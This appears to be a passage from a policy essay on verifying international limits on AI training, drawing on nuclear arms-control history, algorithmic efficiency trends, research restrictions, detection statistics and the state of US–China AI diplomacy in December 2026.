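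Warren also reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would restrict the press, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. This is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because the need for a large industry could explain the small number equally well. The government later dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

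### A bomb on paper

By then the government knew that capable outsiders could work out how to build a simpler bomb. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one using only public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified reports on this Nth Country Experiment, says the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression. They also needed security clearances, because whatever they worked out would be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it was created.

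The laboratory expected the work to take a year. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the design, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. The work lasted until the spring of 1967 but required only about three person-years. One of the laboratory's weapons designers then told Dobson that the bomb would have exploded with a force comparable to Hiroshima's. It was too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it.

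James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers at Los Alamos had not known. Nobody built the weapon. The report identifies plutonium production as the major expense, with a reactor and processing plants that would cost about $60 million and employ several hundred people. Inspectors would have had some chance of finding those plants, but almost no chance of detecting design work done by two people in a library.

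A written design also leaves out much of what a bomb-maker has to know. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapon-making depends partly on tacit knowledge. Their definition, quoted in Physics Today, is knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Designers acquire it through practice and pass it on by working together. If they all retired without training successors, some of it would disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of the weapon. The Nth Country Experiment tested this argument only in part, because its young physicists never had to build anything.

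AI research involves practical skill too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models were nearly impossible to train with one combination of settings, and that the field took years to learn how to enlarge today's standard design efficiently. But once found, the right settings are a short list of numbers that anyone with the code and enough chips can use, so less of the skill would be lost when its discoverers retire.

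### Design work without nuclear material

IAEA safeguards track nuclear material, so they do not cover most weapons design work. A computer simulation of a bomb uses no uranium, so it leaves no particles for inspectors to detect and does not change a plant's material accounts. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare some research, but this research concerns the production and use of nuclear fuel rather than weapons.

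Section T of the 2015 deal with Iran went further by barring Iran from several activities that would help it design a warhead, including computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices. Some of these activities have limited civilian uses, so Iran could seek permission case by case. Brookings notes that the ban had no expiry date, whereas the main limits on Iran's nuclear programme were due to ease after 10 to 15 years.

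But Section T did not mention the IAEA or explain how anyone would check the ban, according to The Algemeiner's *Head of UN Watchdog Highlights Serious Gap in Iran Nuclear Deal Verification*. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, admitted that the agency's "tools are limited" in this area. In 2017 the American ambassador to the United Nations pressed for broader inspections, while Russia argued that the IAEA had no authority over Section T (RFE/RL, *U.S. Says Russia Trying To 'Shield Iran' From Some Nuclear Inspections*, 2017). Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that the critics were disputing the agency's powers, not Iran's conduct. That was a fair description of the dispute, but it offered little reassurance, because an inspectorate with few tools and contested powers would have been unlikely to notice a breach.

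### What a better algorithm does to a limit

Weak checks on design work are tolerable in the nuclear case because a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Designs differ in how much of this material they need, but all need some. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists the material first among the things a state needs to build a bomb. If inspectors can account for the material, they therefore don't need to know who has a design.

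A better algorithm, by contrast, reduces how much of the controlled item a violator needs. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated from hundreds of past language models that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. If a training run needs *N*<sub>0</sub> chips today, then after *t* months it would need

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

A run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 after two years and about 156 after four. A site with 10,000 H100s is already near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. The equivalent for plutonium would be a fall in the significant quantity from 8 kg to 125 grams, and no bulk processing plant could account for its material that precisely.

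More recent estimates of the speed vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute needed has fallen two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes threefold, and also cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of threefold to 60-fold. The next table applies several of these rates to the same run. Its last column gives the time until the run would need only 16 chips, the size of the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

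| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Chips after two years | Chips after four years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2,500 | 625 | 9.3 years |
| 2.8-fold | Halving every eight months | 1,250 | 156 | 6.2 years |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 280 | 8 | 3.6 years |
| 60-fold | High end in Barnett | 3 | Less than 1 | 1.6 years |

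The highest rate could hardly continue for four years, but the others are all plausible and lead to very different treaties. The estimates differ partly because nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers usually estimate it as the gain in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Like a nuclear plant's "material unaccounted for", this estimate is a remainder, so it includes every error in the other figures.

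Better chips lower the cost further. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability 4.5-fold a year, so a $10 million run would cost about $24,000 four years later.

### Do small developers gain as much?

These projections assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by changing one component of a small language model at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Even after adding published estimates for methods they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold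 gain at small scale, whereas Epoch AI's researchers had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

They then compared two network designs at a range of sizes: the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes that help more in larger runs accounted for 88% of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

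This offers a treaty less protection than it seems to, because the small runs Gundlach and colleagues describe use only around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Their 3,360-fold gain applies to runs of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about 24 days. Even the strictest proposed ban starts at nearly 80 times that size, where past gains should have been at least as large.

The findings are more encouraging about future discoveries. A method that helps mainly in large runs can look unremarkable in small ones, so researchers who cannot run large experiments may overlook it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless developers also add compute. But it also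 suggests that developers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A compute limit could thus encourage research that would make the limit less effective.

There is still little evidence on how algorithmic gains vary with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that gains are equal at every scale, and leaves a direct test to later work. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so their figure for 2023 is extrapolated from much smaller models. They also covered innovations only up to 2023, which excludes the later shift to models that reason step by step. They cite an estimate that this shift was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

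### Lowering the limit to keep pace

Negotiators could lower the FLOP limit as algorithms improve. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, Scher and colleagues would have to reduce their limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after about two years, and to 10<sup>22</sup> after about four. Their cut-off for unmonitored clusters would fall from 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to one H100 in two and a half years. They expect that, at this rate, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

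*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the amount of monitored compute must either grow or start large. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a regime that initially covered clusters 27 times smaller than necessary would remain sufficient for three years. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a lower limit makes a secret chip factory more feasible, although the factory would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

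Negotiators would also need to agree on how to measure progress. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of modern models becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs but doesn't improve at all when compared with standard transformers. Progress can also come in jumps that negotiators could not build into a timetable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

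A secret method would be even harder to account for. If one country had an algorithm that needed a tenth of the usual compute, it could use a permitted run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train a model that other countries would need 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to match. Inspectors could measure the run perfectly and still find no violation.

### Restricting the research itself

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Their draft agreement covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Barnett, one of Scher's co-authors, thinks some restrictions of this kind would be necessary to hold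 back AI development for more than a few months.

Scher and colleagues cite several American precedents besides the born-secret rule. A 1951 law lets the government impose secrecy on patent applications, and export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996. But in each case the government was regulating its own citizens and companies, and did not have to convince a rival government that research had stopped.

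To provide that assurance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The workload depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If each team interviewed two people a day for 200 days a year, 25 teams could interview the smaller group twice a year, but the larger group would require 350. Tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, which is too many to interview.

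Inspectors could also look for forbidden knowledge when someone uses it. Under the draft agreement, medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be evidence of illegal research. For algorithms, this is the closest equivalent to environmental sampling, but it works only for runs that inspectors can examine.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find most large secret projects, which would have trouble hiring well-known researchers unnoticed, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might escape detection. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may keep inspectors out of classified laboratories even if no forbidden work is done there. Baker and colleagues also propose interviews and whistleblowing, but only to check large-scale uses of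 compute. An engineer can usually tell whether 10,000 chips were running for a month, but it is much harder to tell whether a colleague's idea counts as research on general-purpose AI.

Publication limits would be easier to introduce, because governments and companies already control much of what researchers release. Barnett notes that large companies and smaller groups still publish efficient methods for training across many sites. Keeping such papers private would slow the spread of these methods but also deprive other governments of one of their few ways to learn how far algorithms have advanced. Nuclear secrecy had less of this drawback, because inspectors could account for plutonium without knowing the latest weapon designs.

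### When AI does the research

Checks on researchers become less useful as AI takes over their work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI development substantially. By 2026, AI companies were reporting that AI had sped up their research, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Tadepalli asks whether such research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. In this model, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, and it also has to do more work per unit of compute. If only its efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. The condition for efficiency is that this ratio exceeds one:

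$$r_E = \frac{\text{growth in efficiency}}{\text{growth in research input}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Both figures are yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If their ratio is above one, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to sustain the next doubling of effort. The estimated ratio is barely above one, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The matching ratio for new tasks is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which could slow the process.

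The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Better data on this rate would also help treaty negotiators, because it largely determines how fast a FLOP limit loses its effect. In principle, a company could report how much its compute needs had fallen without revealing how it reduced them, but inspectors would need to test its models to confirm the figure.

Automated research runs on chips, so it leaves evidence that human thought does not. Compute accounting at a known data center would include this research, but inspectors would still have to distinguish it from ordinary programming work. It may also need few chips. If one chip can run 40 agents, 125 chips could run 5,000, as many as the technical staff of the top AI companies, not counting the chips used for the agents' experiments. A site of that size is far too small for satellites to pick out.

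Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of models that can automate AI research, because nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of one. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. MacKenzie and Spinardi could imagine the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons being lost once the last designers had retired. By contrast, anyone who keeps a copy of a model that has learned to improve algorithms keeps much of the skill.

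## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

Inspectors will still have some doubt about compliance after they have counted chips, searched for hidden data centers and re-run samples of declared training. Verification of weapons treaties has never removed all doubt either. OPCW inspectors visit the average industrial site about once every 25 years, and material accountancy alone could miss several bombs' worth of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. Governments accepted those gaps because they preferred an imperfect treaty to none, but in the 1963 negotiations over nuclear testing they could not agree on how large a gap to accept.

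### Three inspections or seven

Early that year, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, which would also give them a chance to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, while Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

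The choice depends heavily on which violation a government fears. For example, suppose seismologists narrow a year's tremors down to 20 suspicious ones, and inspectors pick some at random.

| Hidden tests among the 20 tremors | Chance that three visits include one | Chance that seven visits include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Neither three nor seven visits would reliably expose a single hidden test. If a better weapon required a series of tests, seven visits would be a strong check and three a moderate one. Better seismology could help more than extra visits by reducing the number of suspicious tremors. If there were only ten, three visits would have a 30% chance of including a single hidden test.

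Besides the gap between three and seven, the two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

### What sensors and joint experiments changed

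Seismologists later became much better at recognising explosions. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake occurs when rock slips along a fault, so the two usually produce different mixtures of waves. But better instruments also led to new disputes. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that limit. American analysts had based their estimates largely on tests in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than the rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was.

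The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed this problem by letting each side measure explosions at the other's test site and compare the results with its distant readings. Some error remained, but both governments now shared an estimate of its size. Negotiators then agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty took effect in December 1990.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it, and it has never entered into force. Sensors had reduced the size of the tests that might escape detection, but senators still had to judge whether the smallest ones mattered. The treaty's monitoring network detects waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. It later picked up all six nuclear tests that North Korea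 announced between 2006 and 2017, the first of which had a yield below one kiloton.

### Finding a significant violation in time

American officials developed a standard for this judgement during the Cold War. The Carter administration called it "adequate" verification, and the Reagan administration preferred "effective". Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, explained the idea in 1988: the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. In symbols, verification is good enough if

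$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{advantage}}$$

where all three times are for a violation large enough to matter. The first runs from the start of the violation until governments are convinced of it, the second is the time they need to counter it, and the third runs from the start until the violator gains a significant advantage.

This standard allows small violations to go unnoticed, which is easier to accept under a high limit than under a total ban. Its weakness is that someone has to define "significant", and a government that wants to reject a treaty can always choose a demanding definition. Small violations can also reveal a government's intentions, so American officials later added that verification should detect patterns of such violations.

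Daley assumes a similar rule in his example of a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. The agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was doing, without capping anything. This is a weaker bargain, but failing to detect a run would do less damage because neither side has given up the right to train.

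### How much warning AI would allow

If training runs were limited to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a violator might secretly use 100,000 H100s to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The next table compares the length of that run with the time that other steps take.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The run passes the limit | 3 days |
| The run finishes | 29 days |
| A challenge inspection under the chemical weapons rules, from notice to preliminary report | At least 11½ days |
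| DeepSeek-R1's extra training, on 512 chips | 12 days |
| From the IAEA board's finding against Iran to its referral to the Security Council | 15 months |
| Construction of a very large data center | 12 to 30 months |

If inspectors gave notice on the third day, their preliminary report would arrive when the training run was half finished. Judging by how long the IAEA board took to act on Iran, a decision on what to do could come more than a year after the run had ended.

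The next question is how large a lead the run would give. One rough measure is the time that states keeping to the limit would need to reach the same capability through better algorithms alone:

$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{size of run} \div \text{limit})}{\ln(\text{yearly fall in compute needed})}$$

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run at ten times the limit gives the violator a lead of about 2.1 years. The lead shrinks to 1.3 years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, and grows to 3.3 years if it falls twofold. At the threefold rate, a run at twice the limit gives a lead of about seven and a half months. Stopping the tenfold run halfway would still leave the violator about a year and a half ahead, and stopping it on the fourth day would leave a lead of about three months. These figures are somewhat optimistic for the violator because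 they assume that algorithms help equally at every size of run and that an interrupted run is as useful as one planned at that length.

Other states that still have 100,000 chips could abandon the limit and finish a similar run in about a month, plus time for preparation, without waiting for better algorithms. A treaty that leaves everyone's chips in place therefore allows both a quick violation and a quick response, while one that destroys chips slows both. Catching up may not be enough if the first country to reach some level of capability can use it to stay ahead, for example by having AI improve its own successors. Daley acknowledges this possibility and says a country that expected such an advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

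Nuclear inspectors also have little time once a state has bomb-ready metal, but the plants take years to build, which gives inspectors a chance of earlier warning. The nearest equivalent for AI is the time needed to acquire chips and build a data center. Inspectors could have a year's warning if they found an undeclared site during construction, but would have only days or weeks if they waited for signs of training. Continuous monitoring would shorten the detection delay for chips already in place, but some alarms would have to trigger a response agreed in advance, without waiting for a diplomatic debate.

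### Six checks that can fail together

Suppose a treaty has six separate checks, each of which catches half of all violations. If they fail independently, the share that escapes all six is

$$0.5^6 = \frac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%$$

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI, which they call "largely independent". As the calculation shows, even mediocre checks would together make a strong system if they were independent. In practice, however, some of the checks depend on the same conditions. Whistleblowing and interviews both work less well if a government employs only loyal staff. Network taps and power sensors both rely on physically secure equipment and on trusted clusters to analyse what they record.

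A small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit. Let *c* be the share of violations in which something that all six checks depend on has failed, and let *q* be each check's chance of missing a violation in the remaining cases. The share that escapes is then

$$c + (1-c)\,q^6$$

If *c* is 10% and each check still catches half of violations overall, *q* is about 44% and the share of violations that escapes all six checks is 10.7%, almost seven times the original figure. Adding more checks could not bring that share below 10%. Money would be better spent on making the checks less alike, for example by having different countries build the equipment and separate teams analyse the results.

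Politics can also make checks fail together. When the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, it lost its visits, measurements and samples at once. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so a state could not end the checks without consequences. Other governments would know that something was wrong, though they might not know what the state was doing.

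### One real alarm in twelve

Checks can also accuse the innocent. Suppose that one of 1,000 monitored data centers is breaking the rule. A test detects violations 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. The expected number of false alarms is 999 × 0.01, or about ten, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 9.99} \approx 8.3\%$$

or about one in twelve. The test itself is quite accurate, but compliant sites outnumber the violator by 999 to one. In a year without any violations, inspectors would still have ten suspicious sites to investigate.

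The six mediocre checks would have the same problem. If each also wrongly flagged 1% of compliant sites, the result would depend on how many checks had to flag a site before inspectors acted.

| Inspectors act when | Chance of catching the violator | Expected false alarms at 999 compliant sites | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check gives an alarm | 98% | 58 | 1 in 60 |
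| At least two agree | 89% | 1.5 | 38% |
| At least three agree | 66% | 0.02 | 97% |

All these figures assume independent errors, so real results would be worse. How good the evidence must be also depends on what follows an alarm. A suspicion with a one-in-60 chance of being right could justify asking an operator for another set of records, but a government would want much better evidence before imposing sanctions or abandoning the treaty. Inspectors could start with the loosest rule and require more agreement at each step, provided the early steps were quick, cheap and unlikely to expose secrets.

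Lower compute limits make the evidence harder to judge because they cover more sites. With 30,000 data centers instead of 1,000, the single test would produce about 300 false alarms for one violator. Under the automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour, inspectors would then visit hundreds of innocent sites.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley mainly argues that the familiar problems of verification reinforce one another in AI, so an improvement in one area can make another worse. One such problem is the trade-off between assurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Better AI analysis can extract more evidence of violations from the same records, but also more secrets. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then cite any remaining doubt to demand further access, which starts the cycle again.

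Power records could follow this course. A government might agree to share them because analysts can use them to learn only whether a data center is training a model. If analysts later had software that let them infer what kind of model it was and how well the training was going, the same records would become more intrusive without any change to the treaty. The government might then ask to share less, which would lead its rival to question its reasons.

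Those who think verification can work can reasonably reply that some methods separate the evidence from the secret. If a trusted cluster reports only whether declared work matches the records, a more capable analyst has little else to examine, and the trade-off becomes much less severe. Baker and colleagues make confidentiality a condition for the methods they consider, and recommend thorough vetting and limits on what the devices can do. This only partly answers Daley, because inspectors would still need some access to buildings and equipment to establish that the cluster was trustworthy and that nobody had bypassed it. Daley also assumes that both countries want some mutual warning, and says that verification cannot create that interest where none exists.

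The Oxford Martin School group allows for technical change by starting from pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Its ratings of different agreements are below.

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
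|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The group is therefore optimistic about the kind of rule that a compute limit would need, but only if governments first make a large investment. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of research and 18 interviews with experts. They list what engineers still have to build or test, including secure enclosures for servers, methods for analysing network traffic, and small clusters that rival states can jointly guard. Neither group can show that its solutions would withstand a determined government's efforts to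 defeat them, because nobody has tested them against one at full scale.

Algorithms would also keep improving during those five years, so inspectors might have to monitor much smaller data centers than they would today. The Oxford group's hardware might work equally well there, but more sites would mean more false alarms and more opportunities for disagreement.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

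Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on them. They have also attracted strong criticism. Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, calls the analogy conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. A country's economy can survive without nuclear weapons but not without computing.

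*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), by two nuclear specialists, argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. This matters for verification because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are computing can't give its rivals an accurate declaration. But putting domestic rules first is difficult because each country fears falling behind. Baker and colleagues describe American and Chinese lawmakers retreating from stricter AI rules for this reason. Domestic rules might be easier to pass if each government could see that the other was enforcing similar ones.

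Panda has doubts about the comparison, but he and McKeon write that verification is one area where nuclear experience offers useful guidance. They advise researchers to prepare technical methods before a political opportunity appears, to settle definitions carefully, and to establish an exchange between verification experts. Daley makes a related distinction, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Inspectors can borrow ideas such as sampling, managed access and agreed uncertainty without assuming that the AI race resembles the nuclear one. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other, and two countries that each hoped to win an AI race outright might never accept that.

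Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They note that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why rival states are investing heavily in it. The risk that an agreement would restrain one side while the other cheated is a serious reason to demand strong checks before signing. But AI's potential power also makes unrestricted competition dangerous, because each government would have to plan for the worst about a rival it couldn't observe. The test-ban dispute ended in a partial treaty, and AI negotiators could similarly begin with the activities they can already check.

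### The position in December 2026

Governments and companies have so far chosen voluntary measures. On 3 December the chairs of President Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a White House accord. Semafor describes the accord as nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors could give American officials a better view of American companies, the domestic work LaRoche and Panda recommend. They would offer China little assurance, because the companies hire them and China is not a party to the accord.

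The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

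Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, because they do not limit either country's AI development and include no verification or enforcement. No treaty gives foreign or international inspectors the right to enter an AI data center.

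Countries without frontier developers could prepare for such a role. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia fund research on AI verification, since it has no leading AI companies to favour and no frontier programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. The paper acknowledges that Beijing would not regard an American ally as neutral. Australia hosts 21 facilities in the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network, and in 1996 it took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly after a single state blocked agreement in the negotiations. One Australian office now handles nuclear and chemical verification, and a newer institute works on AI safety, but neither is responsible for verifying limits on AI.
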